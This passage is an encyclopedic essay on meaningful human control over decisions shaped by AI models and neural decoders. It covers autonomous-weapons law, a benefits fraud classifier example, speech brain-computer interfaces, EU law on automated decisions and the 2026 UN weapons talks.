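# Meaningful human control over decisions shaped by AI models and neural decoders

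## Where the idea comes from and how a decoder enters a decision

Meaningful human control is the kind and degree of control over a system that lets people govern its consequential outcomes and answer for them. The phrase comes from debates about weapons that choose their own targets. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers now apply it to automated cars, surgical robots and software that advises officials, and they disagree about what it requires. Cases are harder when a machine takes over only part of a decision. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office may act on a fraud-risk score from a model, or a paralysed person may speak through a brain implant while a language model completes the words. Both people contribute to the outcome, but it is hard to say how much.

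### Origin in the debate on autonomous weapons

The phrase first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, and it was responding to a promise. The British government had told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011 described it as only "a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors, and held that this would be legal if the system weighed the principles of the laws of war properly. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so human control in that thin sense rules out very little. It asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements:

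- **Information.** The operator knows the target area, the reason the system has proposed this object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- **Action.** A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for what follows.

In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) explained the word "meaningful" more bluntly, saying that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

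The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before its definition was settled. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014) that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" from the end. Without those words, some might mean control over a whole weapon system, and others control over its critical functions or over each attack.

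Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tested the idea against weapons that armies already used. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of scientists, had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that catapult crews never had such awareness and that no one could abort an attack after throwing a stone. Because almost no weapon has met this standard, it cannot be used to identify what autonomy changes. They proposed instead that operators should make informed, conscious decisions, that they should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the action is lawful, and that design, testing and training should give them effective control over the weapon. They did not require that operators be able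 to recall the weapon after launch. They left open whether these requirements amount to a new principle of law or only a way of making sure that people can obey the existing principles.

Many states accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than a ban on autonomous weapons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons: the phrase left room for some autonomous functions, non-specialists could understand it, and it let negotiators avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. But Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, note that even those who favour the requirement have not agreed on what makes control meaningful.

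By 2024 the idea had spread well beyond weapons. The handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce covers automated driving, medicine and care, and decision-support systems as well as the military. In public administration, the problem arises mainly with decision support, since software there usually ranks or flags a case and an official then acts on it. Lawyers connected the idea with the "human oversight" clause in the European Union's draft AI Act. Philosophers connected it with theories of moral responsibility, and some of them began to focus on whether a system responds to human reasons and whether its outcomes can be traced to a person who understands the system, rather than on whether an operator presses the button.

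### Responsibility gaps

All these fields share a worry about responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one meets the conditions of moral responsibility, though it seems that someone should. Abbink and colleagues use the term a little more loosely, for situations in which it is inherently difficult to attribute responsibility to anyone. The difference matters in practice because investigators can sometimes find the person responsible when a complicated system makes them hard to identify, but not when no one is responsible.

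Moral philosophers usually name two conditions for responsibility. The control condition requires that the person governed the act in some suitable sense. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail does not meet it. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might result, so ignorance they could easily have remedied does not excuse them. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a factory mislabelled the vial does not meet this condition, unless the nurse had reason to check.

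Automation can make both conditions harder to meet. A system may act too fast for a person to control it, and even its designers may not know how it works. Because many people help build, buy and run it, each may have only a small share of the control or knowledge. Horowitz and Scharre describe a hypothetical weapon that people design, test and deploy, but that malfunctions and selects the wrong target, one that no person chose. Their real example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 and killed their pilots.

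People can also be blamed too readily. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian after the technical system did not brake in time and the operator on board did not step in. Abbink and colleagues recount that the legal proceedings found only the operator liable, although the American transport safety board also named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause. They caution that the law cannot close a responsibility gap by declaring a person to be in control merely because it would be convenient to hold someone accountable. It needs an independent test of control. Loosening human control also does not always open a responsibility gap or cause harm; their example is that a self-driving car does not drive drunk.

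### Intention, awareness and override

"Control" covers at least three things that an operator may keep or lose. The operator here is the person whose decision the system shapes, including the user of a brain implant. The operator may have an *intention* that the output carries out, *awareness* of what the system is doing and its effects while this still matters, and an *override*, which is any power to stop, correct or reverse what the system does. Someone who swings an axe normally has all three and doesn't need to distinguish them, but when a machine does part of the work, an operator can have some without the others.

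An outcome can match what people intended even when they lack other elements of control. For example, a catapult crew may hit the gate it aimed at behind a high wall, even though the crew could not see the gate or call the stone back.

A person can also be aware of an outcome without intending it or being able to control it. For example, the driver of a partly automated car sees a lorry across the road and realises half a second before the crash that the car is not going to brake, which is too late to prevent it.

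A person can have the power to override a system without knowing when to use it. For example, a night guard might be able to cut the power to a warehouse full of robots at any moment, but someone else sets the robots' tasks and the guard's room has no window or screen.

Mixed cases are more common. A fighter pilot who fires an unrecallable missile at an aircraft beyond visual range has an intention and, through sensors, a fair awareness of the situation, but has no override after launch. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. They say a person does not have meaningful control if they sit in a room and press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, not knowing that each press fires a weapon. That person could always refuse to press. If the light marks a target that a computer has already chosen, the refusal is a *veto*, an override that comes after the system has selected an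 output and before the output takes effect. But the person has no information that would give them a reason to use it.

### The caseworker and the classifier

In a hypothetical office, a caseworker decides whether to investigate people who claim a housing benefit. The office's numbers are also invented, but the mechanism is standard. The caseworker's software contains a classifier, a learned model that assigns each case to a category, here "flag" or "no flag". A decision passes through five steps.

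The classifier starts with *features*, which are facts about the case in numerical form. It uses two: how many deadlines the claimant has missed in the past year, and how many times the claimant has changed address in the past five. The facts come from the claimant's life, and the developers decided which ones to count. The caseworker may have typed some of them in, but contributes nothing else at this stage.

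The model then turns the features into a *score*. During training, the developers gave it old cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusted the weight on each feature until the scores fitted those outcomes as well as they could. Suppose the result is:

z = −2.0 + 0.9 × (missed deadlines) + 0.6 × (address changes)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts any value of z into a number between 0 and 1. A claimant with two missed deadlines and three changes of address has z = 1.6 and a score of 0.83. This step is entirely part of the model. The score can be read as an 83 per cent chance of fraud only if someone has checked that about 83 per cent of the people with such scores committed fraud.

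The next step is the *threshold*, which the agency's managers have set at 0.70. This claimant's score is above it, but the same score would have fallen below a threshold of 0.85. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also puts more honest people under suspicion. Choosing between these is a human judgement, which in this office the managers make rather than the caseworker.

Comparing the score with the threshold produces the *flag*. Designers decide what the caseworker sees on screen, which might be only the words "high risk", the score, or the score and the missed deadlines that raised it. The caseworker's awareness of what the model has done depends heavily on that choice.

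The last step is the *human action*. The caseworker may read the whole file, telephone the claimant, open an investigation, suspend the payments or dismiss the flag. The caseworker contributes judgement and any information the model lacked, such as a hospital stay that explains the missed deadlines. If payments stop only when the caseworker confirms, dismissing the flag is a veto. If the software suspends payments automatically and the caseworker can restore them a week later, the caseworker has an override, but the claimant has gone a week without money.

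### The implant user and the decoder

The caseworker acts on someone else's case after the model has produced its output. When the model decodes the operator's own brain activity, that order is reversed. The implant user first tries to speak, and the model then turns the attempt into words.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) combines a sensor, a decoder and an output device to let brain activity drive a machine. The decoder is a learned model that turns recorded brain activity into a word, a movement, a choice or an estimate of a mental state. Researchers commonly sort BCIs into three kinds by what the user does. *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* credits this division to Zander and Kothe, and a 2026 review, *Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems*, still uses it.

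In an *active* BCI, the person deliberately produces the signal, for example by imagining a hand movement to move a cursor. In a *reactive* BCI, the signal is a response to a stimulus. *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning* gives the example of the P300 speller, which flashes letters on a screen. The user attends to the letter they want, the brain responds automatically when that letter flashes, and the decoder looks for that response. A *passive* BCI reads a state that the person is not using to give commands. In a driving study described in *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices*, the system interrupted a driver's secondary task when it detected a high mental workload, without the driver requesting it. *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* holds that only active and reactive BCIs let people intentionally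 cause the change the machine makes.

A speech implant is an active BCI. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles.

The process begins when she tries to speak, with or without voice. Surgeons had placed *electrodes* in a part of the cortex that helps control the face and mouth, and the electrodes picked up the electrical activity of nearby neurons as she tried to say a sentence. In the tests, the researchers supplied the sentence and showed it to her on a monitor so that they could check the result. In ordinary use, the person also supplies the sentence.

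Software then extracted *spike features*, which are measures of the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons produce. For each electrode, it counted how often the voltage crossed a set level and measured the signal's power in the frequency range of spikes. It grouped these values into short time bins and smoothed them. The engineers had chosen this way of summarising her neural activity.

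A neural network converted the features into *phoneme probabilities*. Phonemes are the distinct sounds of a language, such as the "b" and "p" that separate "bat" from "pat". Every 80 milliseconds, the network gave a probability for each phoneme and for a silence between words. It did this using a learned mapping from her brain activity to sounds. She had helped to make that mapping, because the researchers trained the network on recordings of her attempts at sentences they had given her, which numbered 10,850 by the last day.

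The *language model* then turned uncertain sounds into words. It had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and estimated how likely each word was, given the two words before it. Such an estimate, made before taking the signal into account, is called a prior. If the network gave "b" and "p" nearly equal probabilities, the prior could favour the word that more often comes next in English. The system searched for the word sequence that best fit both the phoneme probabilities and the prior. The woman added no new information at this step, since the prior came from the statistics of English and would have been the same for another user.

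Finally the *displayed sentence* appeared, word by word, as the system's current best guess. She watched the screen, decided when the sentence was complete, and pressed a button to finalize the text. A speech program then read it aloud.

Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, gave a man with ALS a similar system with 256 electrodes. They added two more language models, which turned the word sequence into the most likely English sentence, and a synthetic voice designed to resemble his own before the illness. The system got about one word in forty wrong, compared with about one in four in the 2023 trial. The man also had more to do at the end of a sentence. He could use an eye tracker to select buttons that finished the sentence and had it read aloud, marked it as right or wrong, or let him spell out a word that the decoder had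 missed. If he attempted no speech for six seconds, the system ended the sentence by itself.

People now use such devices outside research sessions. Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, used a combined speech and cursor interface at home almost every day for nearly two years, for a total of more than 3,800 hours. These figures come from the preprint of *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface*, since published in *Nature Medicine* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). Harrell also used the implant to write his share of *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, which he co-wrote with Card.

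## The view that a person must decide, supervise or be able to stop

The oldest account of meaningful human control requires a person to make the decision, supervise the machine that makes it, or at least be able to stop the machine. Many laws and most diplomacy on weapons start from this view, and it has a better argument behind it than general unease about machines.

### Why someone has to judge the case at hand

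The rules of war forbid soldiers to attack civilians, or to attack a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the benefits office, a caseworker may not suspend a payment without good grounds. Rules of this kind bind people, and in each new case someone has to judge whether a particular man is a civilian, whether the expected harm is excessive, or whether two missed deadlines are good grounds for suspending a payment.

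The deciding fact is often one that nobody foresaw. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) repeats roboticist Noel Sharkey's example of a man without a uniform who fires a rifle close to an army platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just killed a wolf that took one of his goats. Similarly, the classifier had no feature for the hospital stay that explained a claimant's missed deadlines. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Haines says that soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or trying to surrender, and she doubts that a machine can recognize the signs as a person can.

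Better sensors may narrow that gap, so the argument cannot rest on the weaknesses of present machines. The legal scholar Gregor Noll, whose work Koecke discusses, argues instead that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires an inner debate, in language, between reasons for and against. In his view, if nobody holds that debate, nobody has applied the law, even if the weapon happens to hit only lawful targets. Accountability is another reason for a person to weigh the decision. A claimant who asks why her money stopped wants the reasons on which someone acted, and a caseworker who only passed on a flag has none to give.

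Noll probably asks for too much. Koecke answers that soldiers in the heat of combat do not reason in words either, and that the Red Cross commentary on the treaty calls proportionality foremost "a question of common sense and good faith". A sceptic can also question keeping the person if a machine would make fewer errors, since a civilian killed in error is no better off because somebody deliberated first. Defenders of the view can reply that a machine's record comes from situations its testers thought of, which may not include the man with the goats. This reply weakens as the record grows longer and more varied. Noll's argument would still hold however good the record was, but only for someone who already accepts that a lawful outcome without a human judgement is not enough.

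### What the person needs besides a place in the loop

Writers on weapons use three phrases for a person's role. A person *in the loop* gives the command to attack. When a person is *on the loop*, the machine gives the command, but the person supervises and can intervene. When people are *out of the loop*, the machine gives the command without them, and they contribute through design and testing. Koecke reports that most scholars take "on the loop" as the minimum.

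At the benefits office, a caseworker who had to confirm each suspension would be in the loop. One who watched a list of automatic suspensions and could cancel them would be on the loop. If nobody had to review the suspensions, the office would be leaving the decisions to whoever built and tested the classifier. The woman in the 2023 speech trial was in the loop for every sentence because she started and finished each one herself.

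Having a person in the loop does little by itself to guarantee meaningful control. In Horowitz and Scharre's example, a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on is in the loop for every attack. Horowitz and Scharre therefore add conditions on what operators know and on how armies design a weapon, test it and train people to use it.

The lawyer Jonathan Kwik compared many such proposals, and Koecke takes from his study three elements that together should produce a fourth. *Awareness* means that operators understand the military goal, what is at stake, how the weapon works and where it tends to go wrong. *Weaponeering* is the ability to judge whether the weapon suits the situation, and to leave it unused if it does not. *Context control* means that, after deployment, operators can adjust the weapon's settings, for instance by limiting how many targets it may shoot in a given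 period, and keep a connection through which they can supervise and abort an attack. The fourth element, *predictability*, means that an operator who intends to engage only lawful targets will, with reasonable certainty, engage no others.

Read strictly, context control would exclude a missile that the pilot cannot recall, which Horowitz and Scharre counted as being under meaningful control. This difference matters less if the pilot has already chosen the aircraft that the missile will hit, because no targeting decision remains after launch. It matters a great deal for a weapon that circles for an hour and selects a target from the vehicles it detects.

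Outside the military, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to oversee a risky AI system effectively: causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access to the relevant parts of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In the benefits office, a caseworker without the authority to dismiss a flag lacks causal power, and one who sees only the words "high risk" lacks epistemic access. A caseworker who has worked through ninety flags without a break may have the authority and the information but too little self-control left to use them. One who wants above all to empty the queue has the wrong intention, even if alert and well informed.

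The last two conditions concern the person rather than the machine. The people who wrote the lists for weapons mostly took these conditions for granted, perhaps because they had a trained soldier in mind. Unlike Noll, Sterz and colleagues justify oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk, so experiments on whether people catch a classifier's mistakes bear directly on whether an office should rely on oversight.

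### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

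The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule just by having a person sign off on the decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidelines on the article. They said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a harder version of the same problem. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies it to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA what information it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept secret the weight it gave each factor. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision. The German court that referred the case had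 found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The formal involvement of a bank employee did not change this. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score without knowing how SCHUFA had made it, and SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision.

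Suppose the benefits agency bought its fraud scores from a contractor, and its caseworkers suspended payments in almost every flagged case. Under the Court's reasoning, the contractor's scoring could count as the decision. The ruling concerned contracts, so a judge would have to extend it to public benefits, and the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Still, the ruling shifted the legal question from whether a person took part to how much that person's judgement affected the outcome.

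Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when lawyers first linked it to meaningful human control, places duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
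- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

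Most of this corresponds to causal power and epistemic access in the account by Sterz and colleagues. The clause on automation bias partly addresses self-control, but a company can help a caseworker stay alert without being able to ensure it. The company has even less influence over whether the caseworker's manager rewards speed.

These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that the Act lists by use. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess who is entitled to benefits or to withdraw benefits, so it would probably cover the caseworker's classifier. The later date is for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

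### The weapons talks up to November 2026

Weapons remain outside these laws. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" on its own. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed that the group agreed on the importance of human judgement and control but struggled to agree on the wording.

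The experts adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Their chair, a Dutch ambassador, summarised it a few days later at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' automatic and unofficial transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records him saying that the report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them, and requires control and human judgement so that their use complies with the law. He said it also specifies how people are to exercise that control, sets out measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and includes provisions on responsibility and accountability.

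Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. It later welcomed the agreed text's requirement of human control and judgement and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, but called the text significantly watered down. The final text does not refer to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch attributed the changes to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also reported that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

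For the view that a person must decide or supervise, the loss of "predictability" is the most serious of these cuts, since Kwik's other elements exist to produce it. A similar requirement survived, however, which the chair described as people being able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect from it in different circumstances. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, shows that he had amended the draft to ask only that the weapon's use and effects *can* be understood, because understanding is difficult to ensure. An operator might therefore use a weapon that meets this requirement without personally understanding it.

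The definition itself bears on who judges the particular case. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained hours before the adoption that the characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. Military personnel may choose a specific group of targets themselves, he said, such as one particular formation, or they may name only a class of targets and leave the weapon to determine which objects to identify, select and attack. He said that a weapon of the second kind stays within the definition, which implies that naming a class of targets does not count as choosing a target.

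States that agreed on the words could still disagree about what they require. At the same meeting, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not demand constant, direct control at every phase. It also read the text as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This reading comes close to the minimal kind of control that Article 36 objected to in 2013. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance with the law, but that each state should decide the form and methods of that control.

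In November the treaty's Review Conference had to decide what to do with the experts' work. The treaty's members act by consensus, so a few states can block a widely supported proposal. An NPR report carried by WGCU named the United States, Russia and Israel as likely opponents of binding rules, and said the United States had proposed a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines. During the conference, campaigners counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

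The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* the participants settled on "develop". In 2028 the experts will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, as Anews notes in a longer account, but states have no binding rule that spells out the role humans must play.

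### A weapon that fires on a brain signal

Researchers have also applied the demand for human control to weapons that a soldier would command through a BCI. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, argued that users must have an unconditional power to override such systems. If an AI system proposes a response to incoming missiles, for example, the user must be able to decide in time whether to carry it out. Koecke, in a more detailed analysis, reached opposite verdicts on two imagined weapons with the same soldier, vehicle and gun.

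A soldier sits far from the battlefield, connected by a neural implant to an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun and a camera. In *Mode A*, an active brain-computer interface (BCI), the soldier looks around with the camera, identifies a target and imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The decoder detects the imagined press and the gun fires. In *Mode B*, a reactive BCI, the system shows him images of the vehicle's surroundings, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds. His brain responds to a target about 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees it. The decoder detects this response and fires at once, before he is aware of having recognised anything. He can shut the whole system down at any time, but he does not decide whether to fire each shot.

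Koecke reviews both under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group is named. The article requires states to examine whether a new weapon or means of warfare would be unlawful. She first argues that the review covers the soldier as well as the gun. An enemy who captured him could not use his gun as they could a captured rifle, because it works only with his mental command. She concludes that he is part of the weapon system but remains a combatant with a combatant's duties, because he keeps his freedom of action.

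Mode A then passes easily. The soldier can hesitate, look again and think before he imagines the press, so he can tell fighters from civilians as well as any other soldier can. He can also weigh the likely harm to civilians.

In Mode B the soldier cannot foresee, guide or veto the command. Koecke cites a 2017 study in which participants viewed rapidly changing images and had to respond to people carrying guns but not to unarmed people. Median error rates ran from 5 to 12 per cent, depending on the set-up. At two images a second, a soldier sees 120 a minute. If 100 of those showed unarmed people and 5 per cent of them set off a shot, the gun would fire at five unarmed people in a minute. Koecke objects that the soldier has no means of ensuring that his brain makes a lawful choice, though she does not claim that a brain could never make one without awareness.

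The Protocol does not mention meaningful human control, so she uses the phrase as shorthand for the soldier's ability to carry out his intention to fight lawfully, an ability the law presupposes. In Mode B, he has to control his own subconscious response rather than the gun.

Koecke rejects an out-of-the-loop standard, under which testing beforehand would replace supervision in battle. In a simulation, the soldier would respond to images without awareness and then review the same situations consciously. If the two sets of judgements always or nearly always agreed, he could trust his responses in battle without supervising them. Her first objection is that tests cannot rule out unlawful shots in every situation that normal use will bring. Second, the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and passing a test beforehand does not fulfil a continuing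 duty. Third, armies must take all feasible precautions, and letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious one. In her view, Mode B can at best equal Mode A in respecting the law, so its only advantage is speed, which does not justify the extra risk. A ban would slow both sides equally, and an army cannot use the fast pace of battle as an excuse if its own weapons set that pace.

Koecke therefore requires the soldier to be on the loop with respect to his own brain, and applies Kwik's elements. Mode B satisfies awareness, because the soldier can learn from simulations when his responses go wrong, and weaponeering, because he can choose not to use the system. He can also adjust its settings during the mission. But Mode B fails the remaining part of context control, because he cannot supervise and abort an attack. His brain response is the earliest sign that he has recognised a target,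 and the gun acts on it before he could object. He can override the system as a whole, but he cannot veto the shot. Koecke concludes that Mode A is lawful and that Mode B is unlawful whatever the circumstances of a particular attack.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that Mode B can never outperform Mode A. Koecke presents this as obvious, but it is an empirical claim, and she gives no error rate for the same people deciding consciously at the same task. Conscious decisions have their own sources of error, such as panic and fatigue. A system could also be built to fire only after the brain had responded to several views of the same person. If tests showed that such a system spared more civilians, the duty to take precautions would count in its favour, and her case against testing would lose its main support. She could still argue that a veto expresses the human agency central to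 legal reasoning, which is close to Noll's position, but she would then have to justify more civilian deaths on that basis.

A soldier who acts quickly and consciously may have no veto either. Once the Mode A soldier has imagined the press, the gun fires, just as a finger that has begun to pull a trigger soon passes the point where it can be stopped. Experiments on how late people can cancel a movement bear on where that point lies. Koecke can answer that the soldier needs no later veto because he gave the command consciously. That answer works well for a soldier who watched the target for ten seconds, but less well for one who fired half a second after a figure appeared in a doorway, and she admits that soldiers in combat often do not ponder their decisions. She must either condemn some ordinary rifle fire or explain why being aware of a shot is enough when there was no time to reconsider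 it.

Her conclusion is also broader than her example. She declares all reactive BCIs unlawful for controlling weapons, but a reactive system need not act before the user is aware of the target. A designer could have the vehicle mark the person to whom the soldier's brain responded and then wait for the soldier to confirm. This would be somewhat slower but would restore his veto. She supports the claim that the response precedes awareness by citing an article by Noll, a lawyer, rather than a measurement of when people become aware of a target. She acknowledges that the division into active and reactive BCIs is somewhat simplified and that her reading of the treaty is open to dispute. On a narrower reading, the duty to take precautions applies only to particular attacks. States could then lawfully develop and acquire a Mode B weapon, but it would remain unsettled when, if ever, they could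 lawfully use it.

### Is the phrase too vague to guide anyone?

The title of Scott Robbins's article, *The Many Meanings of Meaningful Human Control*, sums up a common complaint. If every writer means something different by the phrase, a designer or commander who wants to comply with it does not know what to do. American policy avoids the phrase. A 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. They add that a weapon should carry out its commander's intention, and that more automation sometimes achieves this better than manual control.

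Part of the complaint is easy to answer, because lawyers work with open terms all the time. "Excessive" civilian harm and "feasible" precautions have no numerical definition, yet military lawyers apply them, and the Court of Justice gave "solely" a usable sense by looking at what banks did with a score. "Appropriate" is also no more exact than "meaningful". Even supporters of human control seem willing to give up the word "meaningful". Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* defends draft rules that use the phrase "appropriate human judgement and control", although the group coined "meaningful human control". The programme of side events for the experts' September 2026 meeting, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), included an event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

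The dispute with Washington is therefore more about whether any minimum should hold for every state and every weapon than about a word. Those who want a minimum can point out that the phrase settles clear cases. For example, a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on lacks control under every version its supporters have proposed.

The complaint has more force in harder cases. Mode B passes if testing is enough and fails if the soldier must be able to veto each shot, and both standards have been offered as readings of meaningful human control. The missile that no one can recall passes under Horowitz and Scharre's account but fails on a strict reading of Kwik's context control. In these cases the verdict depends on which components of control are chosen, and the phrase itself adds almost nothing. A legislator or hospital that wants to use it would do better to specify in the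 rule what the operator must know, what the operator must be able to stop, and up to what moment.

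## The view that the system must answer to human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask whether a system's behaviour responds to human reasons, and whether at least one person who helped to design or use it understands it well enough to answer for what it does. That person may be the operator, but may also be an engineer, a manager or a commander far from the scene. By contrast, a rule that lists what the operator must know and be able to stop assumes that the operator is the one who needs control.

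### From a theory of responsibility to two conditions

Philosophers disagree about how much control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. Some hold that responsible people have a special power to act independently of ordinary causes. Machines lack this power, so on this view people may lose responsibility for every decision they delegate to one. Others deny that anyone is ever responsible, in which case there is no responsibility for good design to preserve. *Compatibilists* hold that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided the causes are of the right kind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this view because it allows a machine to be one of the causes.

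They take from it the idea of *guidance control*, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's term for acting from a mechanism that is one's own and responds to reasons. The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. It responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person acting from it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and do so. This responsiveness is missing when someone with a severe fear of open spaces sees every reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour but cannot go. The mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them for it. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin are therefore still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person's mechanism is not their own, because it responds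 to somebody else's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this mechanism to include things outside the person. If a commander attacks with an autonomous weapon, the weapon is part of the process through which the commander acts. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing.

*Tracking* requires a system to respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This sense of responding is borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. A classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates a failure of tracking. It labelled new pictures correctly, but by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures,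 so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record therefore does not establish tracking, which also depends on what the system would have done in other cases. The system must respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts, so that its behaviour would change if the relevant reasons changed.

*Tracing* requires that "at least one human agent in the design history or use context" understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to an earlier, sober decision to drink. When a machine is involved, responsibility may trace back to a different person.

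### Operators without control, and control without an operator

These conditions explain why the button-presser in Horowitz and Scharre's light-bulb example has no control. Pressing the button is the last human action that causes each shot, but nothing the person knows or cares about affects which target the weapon hits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that even a well-informed operator with a real choice can lack control, for instance if events move too fast for a person to respond, or if the operator misjudges what the machine can do.

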